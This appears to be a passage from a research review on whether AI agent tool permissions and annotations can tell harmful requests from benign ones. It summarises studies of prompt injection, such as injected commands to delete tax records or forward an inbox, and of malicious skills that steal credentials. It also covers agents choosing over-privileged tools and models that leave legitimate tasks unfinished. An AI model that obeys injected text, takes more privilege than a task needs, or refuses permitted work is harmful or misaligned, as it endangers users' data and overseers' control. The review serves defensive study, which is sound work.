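Apps in which the researchers found no permissions made up 12% of the malicious apps in 2019 and 67% in 2023, while their share among benign apps rose only from 9% to 13%. The researchers conclude that these apps request no permissions. If they are right, a permission-based detector would have nothing to flag in two-thirds of recent malware. But they searched for permission names in a reconstruction of each app's source code rather than reading the manifest. An attacker could defeat such a search by disguising the code, and one of the study's tables lists these apps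 as failed extractions. Without a check of the manifests, it is unclear whether more malware now requests no permissions.

The labels are another reason for doubt. An app counted as malicious if even one of more than 70 antivirus engines flagged it, so some of the "malicious" apps may have been harmless.

### From apps to agents

An Android classifier labels a particular version of an app, which has one manifest and is malicious or benign no matter who installs it. An agent's tool for sending text messages also has one declaration, but a parent and a stalker can both use it, so no single label fits it.

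The Android results are most relevant to screening MCP servers and skills before installation, because these, like apps, have an author and can themselves be malicious. Even there, declarations may be weaker evidence than they were on Android. Android malware had to declare the permissions its attack needed, but the author of a malicious MCP server can omit or falsify an annotation without weakening the attack. Annotations are therefore more like the app component names that Drebin used, which an attacker could also change freely.

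Much of the early signal also came from crimes that used text messages. Premium-rate fraud and the theft of bank codes were profitable, and few ordinary apps needed to read or send texts, so the permissions to do so stood out. Agents may have a similarly revealing permission, but researchers would have to find it in data on agents. Internet access was almost useless for telling malware from ordinary apps, and most popular MCP servers need it too.

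The problems with test samples apply to agents more directly. Suppose a detector matches Drebin's figures by catching 94% of harmful agent requests and flagging 1% of harmless ones. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct, even though its precision would be 99% on a test set that was half harmful. Attacks written from the same template are equivalent to a malware family. A fair test would keep whole types of attack out of the training data and use attacks that appeared after the training examples.

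Training data for agents is also harder to label. Android researchers can send an old app to dozens of antivirus engines and use their combined verdict. Nobody can do the same for a request to text a phone's location to a number, because its label depends on who typed it and why. Unless a log records those facts, the person labelling the data will be no more able than the detector to tell the parent's request from the stalker's.

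## Whether the permissions that agent tools declare are present and accurate

Nothing enforces MCP annotations, so a tool's author can leave them blank or fill them in falsely. An annotation helps a detector only if it is present and accurate, and if the software running the agent acts on it.

### How many tools carry annotations

In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) counted the annotations on tools in the official MCP registry, a public directory of servers. Their snapshot of 27 July 2026 contained 18,688 servers. They requested a list of tools from each server that had an internet address, about half of the total, without running any tools. 4,838 servers returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools.

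| Share of tools | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one annotation | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four annotations | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| Destructive field set on a read-only tool | 52.8% | 26.0% |
| Destructive field set where it applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Declares a destructive operation | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The destructive field is set on 65.8% of tools, but most of these are also marked as read-only, which already implies that they are not destructive. Only 12.9% of all tools have the field set and are not marked as read-only, and 3.1% of all tools, about 3,000, are marked as destructive.

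One publisher runs 1,274 of the servers that replied and supplies 45.0% of the tools, and it fills in all four fields for every tool. The most common combination of values (read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat and in contact with the outside world) appears on 39.9% of all tools, but on only 7.3% of those from other publishers. Trofimov and Novikov call this combination the publisher's template. A value copied from a template may be true, but it is poor evidence that anyone considered the individual tool.

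A client that follows the protocol's defaults assumes the worst about a blank field, so it treats a tool marked as destructive the same as one whose destructive field is blank. Only the reassuring values (read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat, closed domain) change the client's behaviour, and they can only make it less cautious.

The census left out servers that run on the user's own computer. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, randomly sampled 400 of these servers from one common type and managed to start 195. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no annotations. Among the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had none. A missing annotation on one of these servers therefore reflects the server author's habits, not the tool. In a hand-picked set of well-known servers, only 41.5% of tools lacked annotations, so studies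 of popular servers overstate how common annotations are.

Neither count measures how often the tools that most need a warning have one. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Neither Side Confirms*, using the source code of 1,000 server projects from the registry. They called a tool destructive if it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They estimate that 70% of such tools have neither a confirmation step nor an annotation marking them as destructive (95% confidence interval 43% to 88%). Language models did most of the labelling. Two people checked 60 of the tools and agreed with the models on the type of confirmation for 58.

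### How often descriptions match the code

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), compares tools' descriptions (their names, expected arguments and explanatory text) with what their code does. The study did not check annotations such as read-only marks, so it shows how reliable tool authors' statements are in general, but not how often those marks are true.

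The researchers' program, DCIChecker, finds each tool in a server's Python code. It collects the function that implements the tool and the functions called from there, up to three levels down. A language model then compares this code with the tool's description twice, using one prompt to judge whether the two agree and another to judge whether they conflict. If the answers differ, the model is given a third prompt to weigh the reasons for each.

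The program's accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On 400 tools that people had also checked, it found only 47% of the mismatches with the first prompt alone. With the second, it found all of them, but 21% of its alarms were false. With all three prompts, it found 97% of the mismatches, and 4% of its alarms were false.

DCIChecker extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers, of which 17,030 had both a description and code to compare. It flagged 1,907 of these (11.2%, or 9.9% of all extracted tools) for a mismatch between the two. It flagged at least one tool in 35% of the servers.

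The true mismatch rate is probably a little higher. Of the 400 hand-checked tools, the program had flagged half and cleared half. The reviewers found that it was wrong about 8 of the flagged tools and 5 of the cleared ones. If those error rates hold for the full collection, the program missed about 380 mismatches, and about 13% of the tools have one. Its detection rate would then be about 83%, lower than in the sample because cleared tools make up a much larger share of the full collection.

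About three-quarters of the flagged tools have descriptions that misstate what the tools do. The most common fault, at 35.4%, is a description that includes something the code cannot do. Other descriptions leave out a function, are too vague to interpret, or describe a different task. For example, one "weather forecast" tool looks up exchange rates.

In the remaining quarter, the main fault is an undeclared side effect, such as heavy use of resources, a lasting change to the system or data sent elsewhere. For example, one tool is described as converting a local PDF file, but it uploads the file to an outside service. These cases matter most to a permission checker, and they make up just under 3% of the tools examined. An exaggerated description usually just makes a task fail, but it can be dangerous if it includes a safeguard that the tool lacks. One trading tool's description says that the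 user must approve each order, but the code submits the order immediately.

Android apps, by contrast, tended to request more permissions than they needed. Felt, Chin and colleagues measured how often this happened in *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011), using Stowaway, a program that compared the permissions an app requested with those its code needed. An app that requested too few permissions would have failed when it tried to use a missing one, so developers had a reason to add missing permissions but little reason to remove unnecessary ones. Pandey and colleagues note that research on browser extensions and voice assistants also found excessive requests. Unnecessary permissions make a detector more likely to flag harmless apps, while undeclared side effects make it more likely to miss dangerous tools.

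### Careless and deceptive declarations

Several findings by Shi, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the wrong descriptions come from carelessness, although the researchers did not try to establish why each one was wrong. MCP's Python software can take a tool's description from the comment at the top of its function, which the programmer may have written for colleagues or forgotten to update. Another 11.3% of tools had no description. Just 8% of the servers contain 60% of the mismatches, and servers with several mismatches tend to repeat the same kind, as would happen if a programmer had copied one piece of code many times.

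A single mismatch between a tool's description and its behavior is rarely enough to show the cause. One tool is described as only echoing a message, but it also returns the server's secret key. The extra line could be left over from testing or be an attempt at theft, and the description is false either way.

For a detector, the two causes have different effects. In this invented example, half of benign tools and a tenth of malicious ones are read-only:

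| Authors' behaviour | Malicious tools marked read-only | Benign tools marked read-only | Effect of the mark on the odds of malice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tell the truth | 10% | 50% | Cut to a fifth |
| One in five gets it wrong at random | 26% | 50% | Cut to about half |
| Malicious authors always claim read-only | 100% | 50% | Doubled |

Random mistakes make a read-only declaration weaker evidence that a tool is safe, but deliberate lies make it evidence that the tool is malicious. Suppose every malicious tool is declared read-only, along with half of the benign ones. A client that skipped approval prompts for read-only tools would then skip them for every malicious tool but only half of the benign ones. A low overall error rate is therefore little reassurance, because the few false declarations may belong to the most harmful tools.

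### What skills leave undeclared

A skill's list of allowed tools lets the skill use those tools without approval prompts, but does not stop it from using others. A reviewer who treats the list as a full disclosure of the skill's access will see only the tools the author wanted to exempt from prompts.

Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. They used a language model to infer from each skill's files what the skill could do, and found evidence that half could run shell commands, 35% could read files, 31% could use the network and 13% could reach credentials such as passwords and access keys. Seven in ten had at least one capability that the researchers class as elevated.

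Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header listed any tools. Even if every one of those belonged to the 4,431 skills with an elevated capability, at least 82% of that group would have declared nothing. The researchers tested the lists for accuracy, leaving out credentials, which the format has no term for:

- 59% of the 770 lists omitted something the skill could do.
- 39% included something it did not appear to need.
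- 22% matched.

The first two groups overlap because 157 lists contained both errors, which looks more like confusion than deceit. Authors also tended to omit shell and network use but list file reading unnecessarily.

Omitting a tool from a skill's list misleads reviewers but leaves the agent's usual permission prompts for that tool in place. Listing an unnecessary tool removes the prompts for it, so the skill can use that tool without asking. Skills on ClawHub listed tools more often than skills on the other marketplace, skillsmp (17.7% versus 9.9%), but more of their lists left something out (88% versus 31%).

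These rates depend on a scanner built by Metano Labs, where several of the researchers work, and nobody outside the company has evaluated it. If the scanner reports capabilities that a skill doesn't have, complete lists will look incomplete. However, a smaller check also found that lists were often incomplete. When an agent ran the skills in a closed environment, 91 of those with lists used a capability that could have been listed, and 54 of the 91 used one that was missing from their list.

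### Whether clients act on annotations

The MCP specification says that a person should always be able to deny a tool call, but it doesn't require clients to ask for approval. Yao and colleagues traced the default behavior of 41 popular open-source clients, including 25 finished applications and 16 developer kits for building agents. Seven ask before ordinary tool calls, 32 (including all the developer kits) have no approval step, and Qwen Code lets a language model decide.

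The remaining client, OpenAI's Codex CLI, uses the annotations to decide whether to prompt for approval. It skips the prompt if a tool is marked as read-only and not destructive, or as non-destructive and limited to a closed domain. Microsoft's VS Code, one of the seven that ask, skips its prompt for tools marked as read-only. Marking a tool as destructive made no difference in 39 of the 41 clients. Few of these clients consult annotations when deciding whether to prompt, although the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol say that is what annotations are most often used for.

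*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, by Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), covers many more clients in less detail. It used a language model to classify the code of 1,723 applications on GitHub. According to this classification, 37.2% of the applications make a tool call wait for the user's approval, 77.2% let users switch servers or tools on and off in advance, and 20.0% have neither control. The approval figure is close to that of the smaller study, in which 8 of the 25 finished applications (32%) had a rule-based approval step on by default.

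A server can also ask for confirmation itself, by sending a question that the client shows to the user. But Yao's group estimates that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation, and many of the rest accept confirmation from the agent. The group found 168 destructive tools that try to ask the user by default. If the client can't pass on the question, 38 of them refuse to run, 30 run anyway, and 100 accept a confirmation that the agent can supply. Some developers rely on the client to ask. One mapping server skips its own confirmation because, according to its documentation, clients already check destructive calls.

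In one of the researchers' tests, a user told an agent to list some notes and delete one called "old draft". The list contained an injected instruction to delete the user's tax records as well. Four inexpensive models followed the injected instruction in 479 of 960 runs, while a fifth never did. Some of the runs used a tool that required the agent to set a confirmation field. When the injected text did not mention this field, the models still set it in 127 of 169 attempts to delete the records.

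### What an untrusted hint is worth

MCP's designers disagreed about annotations from the start. Spahr-Summers doubted that a flag was useful if a client could not trust it. Basil Hosmer went further, arguing that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including the tool's display title.

The maintainers argue for keeping annotations because some uses do not depend on trust. A false title does little harm, and a policy engine can weigh an annotation against other evidence. But they accept Hosmer's point for the read-only annotation, since skipping a prompt makes sense only if the client trusts that annotation. For each proposed annotation, they now ask what a client would do differently because of it and whether it is useful without trust.

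Much of the disagreement depends on whether an annotation makes the client more or less careful. A client can safely accept a warning from an unknown author, because a malicious author gains nothing by marking a tool as destructive. But a malicious author would mark a harmful tool as safe, so the client needs a reason to trust the author before accepting that label. Warnings add nothing for a client that already treats every tool as destructive, but most clients don't. Yao and colleagues estimate that about 20% of destructive tools carry a destructive annotation and no other safeguard. A client that currently never asks the user for confirmation could start asking before it runs those tools, without having to trust whoever wrote them.

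A false declaration does no damage, or very little, in these conditions:

- It makes the tool look more dangerous than it is, which costs the user an unnecessary prompt.
- The client never acts on it. True declarations are then useless too.
- The client uses it only to add checks.
- Something else enforces the limit. If a sandbox blocks network access, a tool falsely marked as working in a closed domain still cannot send data out.

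A false declaration that a tool is safe does damage when it removes the last check before a harmful call. To estimate how often this could happen, Yao's group paired 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 applications and calculated the effect of different defaults. The last column covers harmless tools that an automatic search had first marked as possibly destructive.

| Default | Destructive tools that run without approval | Destructive tools that refuse to run | Harmless tools that prompt the user |
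|---|---|---|---|
| Current behaviour | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every client passes on servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Clients ask unless a tool is marked read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Servers refuse unless the user answers | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

The third default accepts annotations that mark a tool as read-only or non-destructive. It still removes most of the unapproved calls, because few destructive tools carry such annotations. Those that do account for the remaining 5.4%. Including destructive tools that the automatic search had missed raises the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 clients. Both estimates assume that tool authors are honest, since a malicious author could avoid every prompt by marking every tool as read-only.

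Some of the remaining calls may not involve a false declaration. Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive, but under MCP's definitions it is an addition, so a developer can truthfully mark a text-message tool as non-destructive. Under the third default, an agent could text a phone's location to a stranger without asking the user. A client that skipped the prompt only for read-only tools would ask first, but would also interrupt the user for many more harmless calls.

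## Whether permissions separate harmful from benign agent requests

None of the agent studies described below directly tests how well declared permissions separate harmful requests from benign ones. A direct test would take a large sample of agent requests labelled as harmful or benign, list the permissions each request involves, and measure how well those permissions alone identify the harmful ones, with separate results for messaging, location and payments. Some of the studies compare harmful and benign requests that use the same tools, which shows what permissions cannot detect. Others enforce permissions or combine them with other evidence, and count the attacks that get through.

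The studies also cover the three categories unevenly. A test of injected instructions includes an attack on email, and a benchmark for office agents includes payments, but no study reports a result for requests to share a phone's location.

### Requests that all use one tool

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven small open-weight models a single tool, which fetches the text of a web page. They took 296 harmful tasks from an existing benchmark and matched each with a real page on the same topic. In the harmful version of each request, the user asks the model to carry out the task using the page. In the benign version, the user asks for a summary of the same page.

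Every request therefore needs the same permission, so the total variation distance between the permission distributions for harmful and benign requests is zero, and a detector that uses only permissions can do no better than chance. A read-only annotation would not help either, because it would be true of the tool whether the request was harmful or benign.

The models partly distinguished between the two versions, fetching the page for an average of 62% of the harmful requests and 99% of the benign ones. When they fetched it for a harmful request, GPT-4o judged their answer harmful about three-quarters of the time. GPT-4o's judgments matched a human reviewer's on 86% of a sample.

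Some of the harm involved no permission. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 8% of the harmful requests, but it gave harmful answers to another 60% from what it already knew. Removing the tool would not have prevented those answers.

Nawal and colleagues also tried to discourage misuse through the tool's description and a safety warning in the system prompt. Across the six models with complete results, this lowered the average share of harmful requests that led to a fetch from 57% to 43%. One model fetched slightly more often than before.

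To find out what the models were reacting to, the researchers split 147 of the harmful requests into a topic, an action and a detail such as "step by step", then replaced or removed one part at a time. Replacing the harmful action with a neutral one, such as "describe", changed the rate of fetching by 19 percentage points. Replacing the topic changed it by 8 points, and removing the detail by 7. The tool's permission doesn't show which action the user wants, because fetching a page is the first step in every request.

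#### A detector trained on easy examples

The researchers then built two detectors that use evidence other than the permission. One reads the model's internal state just before it decides whether to fetch the page, and the other counts short sequences of letters in the request. To create benign training examples, the researchers took the harmful requests, made the topic and action neutral, and removed the detail. Both detectors seemed to work very well on examples of this kind, with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99.

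These benign examples were easy to classify because they contained nothing alarming, so the team had GPT-4o write 296 harder ones that kept the harmful topic but had a protective, educational or fact-checking goal. The detector based on the model's internal state flagged 91% to 100% of them as harmful at its original cut-off, depending on the model. It had apparently learned to recognise harmful topics rather than harmful goals.

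Retraining with the harder examples largely solved the problem in this test. With the cut-off set to flag 5% of benign requests, the retrained detectors caught at least 98.4% of the harmful requests for which a model had fetched the page. Without retraining, the internal-state detector caught between 19% and 86% at the same false-positive rate. The detector that used only the letters in the request did about as well as the internal-state detector, so the wording of the request contained nearly all the useful information.

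These figures probably overstate how well the detectors work. GPT-4o wrote all the harder benign requests, and a program that counts letter sequences could learn to recognise GPT-4o's phrasing rather than a harmless purpose. A false-positive rate of 5% is also high for everyday use. If 1% of requests were harmful, only about one flag in six would be correct.

### Pairs that differ in a fact, not in the request

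In the retrieval study, the harmful and benign requests had different wording. But a parent and a stalker may type the same words, so a detector that reads the request can fail too. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DEPUTYBENCH*, built 188 pairs of office tasks that come closer to this case. Both tasks in a pair give the agent the same role, tools and business goal, but the person asking is entitled to the action in only one.

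In one pair, a supervisor asks the agent to approve a payment of 86,400. The supervisor's usual limit is 100,000, but a notice in the company's records lowers it to 50,000. The notice is already in force in the harmful version and takes effect later in the benign one. The two versions differ only in this date, which appears in neither the request nor the payment tool.

The agent has to look up or combine records in 155 of the 188 pairs, and 115 of those 155 have identical user messages. A detector given only the declared permissions would perform at chance on all 188 pairs, and adding the user message would not help with those 115.

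Zhao and Lin ran 12 models on the pairs, in a simulated company where nothing blocked a forbidden action. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Avoided the forbidden action | Completed the legitimate task | Did both in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 | 98.2% | 94.2% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.3% | 92.7% | 89.3% |
| GPT 6 Astra | 99.1% | 84.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT 6 Luna | 86.1% | 76.7% | 64.6% |
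| Seed 2.1 Turbo | 62.7% | 90.6% | 56.3% |

An agent that refused every request would score 100% in the first column and zero in the other two. GPT 6 Astra almost never took a forbidden action, but it left about one in six legitimate tasks unfinished. Seed 2.1 Turbo had the opposite weakness, taking forbidden actions more often. Pairing harmful tasks with benign counterparts shows when an agent avoids harm at the expense of legitimate work. AgentHarm, an older benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, also includes benign counterparts.

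A more tightly controlled experiment with six models and 28 tasks kept the wording of the request fixed and changed only the authorisation record and the details that had to change with it. The models completed 89.5% of the authorised tasks and carried out the forbidden action in 3.8% of the unauthorised ones. The difference of about 86 percentage points came entirely from the company's records.

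The models were less reliable when the deciding record was missing. On the 27 tasks that allowed a comparison, they carried out the restricted action in 10.3% of runs without the record, compared with 3.5% of runs where the record clearly ruled it out. Four privacy tasks, some of which required a running total of the data already sent abroad, accounted for 61 of the 100 actions taken without the record. Without those four tasks, the gap shrank to 1.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

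An agent asked to text a phone's location usually doesn't know who is asking, because it has no record of who is holding the phone. These results suggest that good agents would often stop if they had been told to verify who was asking. They are weaker evidence about whether an agent would think to check without being told, since an office agent works under written policies and a phone's agent may have none.

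The scores come from automatic checks on what each agent did. The checks were correct on 266 of 284 difficult cases held back for testing. Agents based on Claude drafted the tasks, and two security experts then verified the correct answers.

### Injected instructions and SkillGuard's manifests

Permissions have a better chance against injected instructions, because an attacker may want something that the user's task does not require. SkillGuard, the system built by Pan and colleagues, gives each skill a manifest and enforces it as follows:

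1. When the agent loads a skill, SkillGuard reads the manifest. Each entry names a permission and says whether to allow it, deny it or ask the user. An entry can also set limits, such as access only to files in the current project.
2. Before each tool call, SkillGuard works out which permission the call needs and looks for a matching entry.
3. If the call is a shell command, a language model reads the command and any script it would run, and lists the permissions they need. SkillGuard checks those as well.
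4. SkillGuard blocks the call if the manifest does not cover it.

Suppose a skill for editing documents contains an injected step that looks like a routine backup but uploads the document to a stranger's server. The manifest lets the skill read and write files but not send data to the web. SkillGuard finds the upload in the backup script and blocks it, without having to classify the step as malicious.

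The researchers tested SkillGuard on 50 skills, each in a safe version and two attacked versions. One attack was disguised as a natural part of the work, and the other was obvious. Three agents ran every attacked skill with and without SkillGuard:

| Agent | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
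| Codex CLI | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 97.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Code | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 70.7% → 70.7% |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

SkillGuard cut successful attacks from 108 to 58 in 300 runs. With the same manifests, they fell by about a third in Gemini CLI and by almost three-quarters in Codex CLI. Codex CLI was also the only agent that completed fewer legitimate tasks, so SkillGuard may simply have obstructed it more. Even without a manifest, most attacks failed against Claude Code, partly because it refused or stopped to ask, and partly because it often failed to finish complicated tasks of any kind.

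The last column comes from runs that contained a disguised attack. The researchers did not report how often SkillGuard blocks legitimate work in skills that nobody has tampered with (its false-positive rate). SkillGuard increased the amount of text the models processed by about 25% on average.

The test may understate SkillGuard's protection because the system automatically approved every request to use a permission that the manifest declared. Pan and colleagues argue that a real user would have refused some of the suspicious requests. The test may also overstate the protection, because two of the researchers wrote the manifests by hand from the safe version of each skill, so the attacker had no chance to add the permissions an attack needed. A malicious skill author could declare web access from the start, and SkillGuard would then allow the upload unless the user objected. A reviewer could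 still see that declaration and question why a document editor needed to send data to the web.

#### Attacks that stay within the manifest

The researchers describe two kinds of attack that SkillGuard failed to stop. In one, the injected text told the agent to forward every message in an inbox to another address, supposedly for monitoring. Forwarding a message needs the same two permissions as sending one, and the email skill had already declared both. In the other, the attacker told the agent to replace politically sensitive words in a document. The harm lay in the new words, while the edit itself involved reading and writing the file, as any editing task does.

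The email case is the clearest evidence about messaging permissions in these studies, and it supports the sceptical view. The permission to send was accurate, necessary and enforced, but it allowed the agent to send a copy of the entire inbox as well as a single reply.

Part of the problem is that SkillGuard's vocabulary has no category for messages, payments or the user's location. It divides what a skill can use into 21 kinds of object, including files, source code, web pages, cameras and secret keys. The email skill's manifest therefore has to describe sending an email as posting data to the web and calling an outside service, permissions that also cover thousands of unrelated actions.

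Pan and colleagues checked this vocabulary against 1,260 public skills. Of these, 784 contained instructions to use a specific resource, and the 21 kinds covered 1,407 of the 1,408 uses found. This coverage is good, but it is easy to achieve with broad categories. For example, "calling an outside service" would cover a weather lookup, a bank transfer and a text message.

The researchers propose listing the web addresses that a skill may contact. This would stop an email skill from sending the inbox to an unfamiliar server, but it would not stop the forwarding attack if the messages went out through the user's normal email service. A limit on recipients or on the number of messages would address that attack more directly, though it could interrupt a user who wants to forward many messages.

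### Malicious tools with honest descriptions

A malicious tool can copy the description of a benign one. Ravindran and Deochake (2026) tested this in *ToolGuardian* with 16 MCP tools, eight benign and eight malicious. The malicious tools were altered versions of real open-source tools. They kept the original descriptions and functions but also did something harmful, such as sending database records to an outsider.

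ToolGuardian turns the evidence about a tool into a list of simple facts, for instance that it can run commands or use the network. It then applies a fixed set of logical rules to decide whether to reject the tool, admit it with restrictions or a warning, or admit it freely. The researchers started with the tool's description and documentation, which is the evidence closest to a declared permission, and added more in stages:

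| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected | Malicious tools restricted or given a warning | Benign tools rejected | Benign tools restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description and documentation | 5 of 8 | 0 | 5 of 8 | 3 |
| Also calls to the operating system | 5 of 8 | 3 | 0 of 8 | 8 |
| Also effects seen in a test run | 6 of 8 | 2 | 0 of 8 | 8 |
| Also source code | 7 of 8 | 1 | 2 of 8 | 6 |

With descriptions alone, the rules rejected malicious and benign tools at the same rate, so a rejection did not help distinguish them. According to the published counts, the rules admitted the other three malicious tools without restriction, but not the other three benign tools.

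Monitoring the tools' calls to the operating system, such as those to open files or contact the network, stopped the rules from rejecting any benign tools but did not lead them to reject any more malicious ones. The test run, in which ToolGuardian recorded each tool's effects in a controlled environment, exposed one more malicious tool. Reading the source code exposed another, but the rules then also rejected two benign tools. One of these was a program for controlling the terminal, which could run commands and capture the screen. These capabilities are dangerous, but the tool needs them for its job.

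Rejections alone understate how much the rules affected benign tools. No benign tool was admitted without restrictions at any stage. Once the rules considered observed behaviour, they restricted all eight benign tools and every malicious tool they did not reject. The restrictions therefore did not help distinguish the two groups, though they may still limit damage.

Ravindran and Deochake also compared the logical rules with a hand-coded risk score and a language model. All three performed equally well when they had the test-run evidence. When it also had source code, the risk score rejected all eight malicious tools but also five of the eight benign ones. When it had only descriptions, the language model rejected nothing and issued warnings for five of the malicious tools.

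These rates are very uncertain because the sample has only 16 tools. Even if the rules wrongly rejected 30% of all benign tools, they would still reject none in about one of every 17 samples of eight benign tools.

#### Combinations of honest tools

ToolGuardian can also check tool calls while an agent works. In one of the researchers' examples, the agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub. Both tools are benign, and each call is acceptable by itself, but the sequence can send private records to an outside service. ToolGuardian blocks the sequence because of this risk, which is also why Willison considers such sessions dangerous in his account of the "lethal trifecta".

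With complete rules, all three methods made the right decision in all 20 test scenarios. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the scenarios and the rules together, so a perfect score mainly shows that the rules work as intended. Removing the rules about combinations from the hand-coded method gave a more useful result. The method still judged all 12 single-call scenarios correctly, but it missed four of the eight that involved several steps. Permissions were therefore more informative when the checker considered them across the whole session, at least in scenarios written to include such combinations.

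#### What malicious skills ask for

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for malicious skills in two public registries. The team collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 and searched them for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran these in a closed environment containing fake passwords and keys, and two researchers reviewed the ones that behaved suspiciously. This process confirmed 157 malicious skills, or 0.16% of the collection. The registries removed all 157 after the team reported them.

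The malicious skills rarely requested more permissions than their function needed. Of the 632 flaws the researchers labelled in them, only four were excessive permission requests, while 159 involved downloading and running outside code and 112 involved collecting passwords or access keys. A detector that flagged only excessive requests would have caught at most four of the 157 skills, or 2.5%.

A skill normally runs with all the user's privileges, so unlike Android malware, it does not need to request permissions. One malicious skill was presented as a calculator but secretly gave an attacker control of the user's computer. Its description gave no hint of this, and 115 of the 157 skills likewise had functions that a reader could not have guessed from their documentation.

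These data do not show how much a combination of capabilities raises the odds that a skill is malicious. Liu and colleagues report that 58 of the malicious skills both collected credentials and sent data out, more than chance would produce, and they argue that the combination signals intent. But they calculated this only among malicious skills. Ordinary skills that log in to an online service also read a key and send data, and Liu and colleagues do not report how many do so.

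A single attacker produced 54% of the malicious skills, mostly by using a template to impersonate well-known brands. A detector could therefore score well by recognising that attacker's skills, just as it could by recognising a large Android malware family. The total is also a minimum, because most of the unconfirmed candidates the researchers sampled contained triggers that had not fired during the one-minute test.

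Suppose malicious tools were as rare as these confirmed skills. Even if ToolGuardian's rules with test-run evidence wrongly rejected only 1% of benign tools, only about one in nine rejected tools would be malicious. ToolGuardian's sample is too small to rule out a false-positive rate of 30%, at which about one in 250 rejected tools would be malicious.

### Agents that choose more privilege than they need

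Overreach is the harm to which permissions are most directly relevant, because the permission itself can be the problem. Suppose a user asks what is on the calendar today. One tool can read only the calendar, and another can also read email and files. Either can answer the question, but the broader tool exposes far more data if something goes wrong.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) uses 544 simulated tasks to test whether agents choose lower-privilege or higher-privilege tools. Each task came with three tools of each kind, and two language models and human reviewers checked that any of the six could complete it. Lower-privilege tools sometimes returned temporary errors, such as a failed connection, that were not caused by missing privileges. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool before trying all three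 lower-privilege ones.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of the tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

Errors caused much of the over-privileged tool use. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in only five tasks, but did so in another 13 after one lower-privilege tool had failed and in 35 more after two had failed. A check at the start of the task would therefore have missed most of these choices.

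Most of the models were especially likely to choose tools that used administrator rights or skipped a safety check, and less likely to choose tools that affected more people or systems than the task required. Qwen3-8B, for instance, chose a tool that skipped a check in 87% of the tasks that offered one, but a tool that affected more than the task required in 37%.

Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce their over-privileged tool choices. Yang and colleagues tested two models before and after such training. Scores for harmful behaviour on AgentHarm fell from 67.4% to 10.5% in the first model and from 41.9% to 6.7% in the second. Over-privileged choices fell from 68.8% to 62.5% in the first model but rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the second. Refusing a harmful request and choosing the narrowest tool for a benign one seem to be largely separate skills.

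Training aimed at the problem worked better. The researchers trained models on examples of careful choices, then rewarded them for trying lower-privilege tools first. This reduced Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no change in its general abilities. Instructions in the prompt also helped, but less so once tools began to fail.

A monitor could catch these choices by comparing the privileges of the available tools, if it knew which tools were sufficient for the task. The benchmark provides this information, but a real monitor would have to work it out. SkillScope's results suggest that this is feasible for skills, since comparing actions with the user's task removed most of its false alarms.

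The declarations would also have to be detailed enough to distinguish the calendar tool from the broader one. Google's access scopes would do this, but MCP's read-only annotation would be true of both tools.

The models overreached while serving honest users, as in OverAct's tests, so a high-privilege call is a good reason to suggest a narrower tool but weak evidence that someone has hijacked the agent. Outside the benchmark, the narrower tool may also be unable to finish the job, and blocking the switch to a higher-privilege tool would then stop legitimate work.

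### Results by source of harm

The table brings together what permissions contributed in each case. The figures come from different tests, so the rows are not a ranking.

| Source of harm | What permissions caught | What they missed | Cost to benign use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | Nothing, when the harmful and benign requests used the same tools | Harm that depends on the user's purpose or authority, and harmful answers that need no tool | Blocking the shared tool would block the benign requests too |
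| Injected instructions | Attacks that needed a permission missing from the manifest; successful attacks fell from 36% to 19% of runs with SkillGuard | Mass forwarding of email and harmful edits to documents | Completed tasks fell from 87% to 81% in runs with disguised attacks; no figure for untouched skills |
| Malicious tool | 5 of 8 tools from descriptions and documentation; 6 of 8 with observed behaviour | Copies with honest descriptions, and skills that already have full access; at most 4 of 157 malicious skills asked for too much | 5 of 8 benign tools rejected from descriptions and documentation; all 8 restricted with observed behaviour |
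| Overreach by the agent | Potentially, any higher-privilege call for which a narrower tool would do; Yang and colleagues did not test a detector | Excessive use of a permission that the task really needs | Unknown; a strict rule could stop a switch that the task requires |

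## How well users judge permission requests

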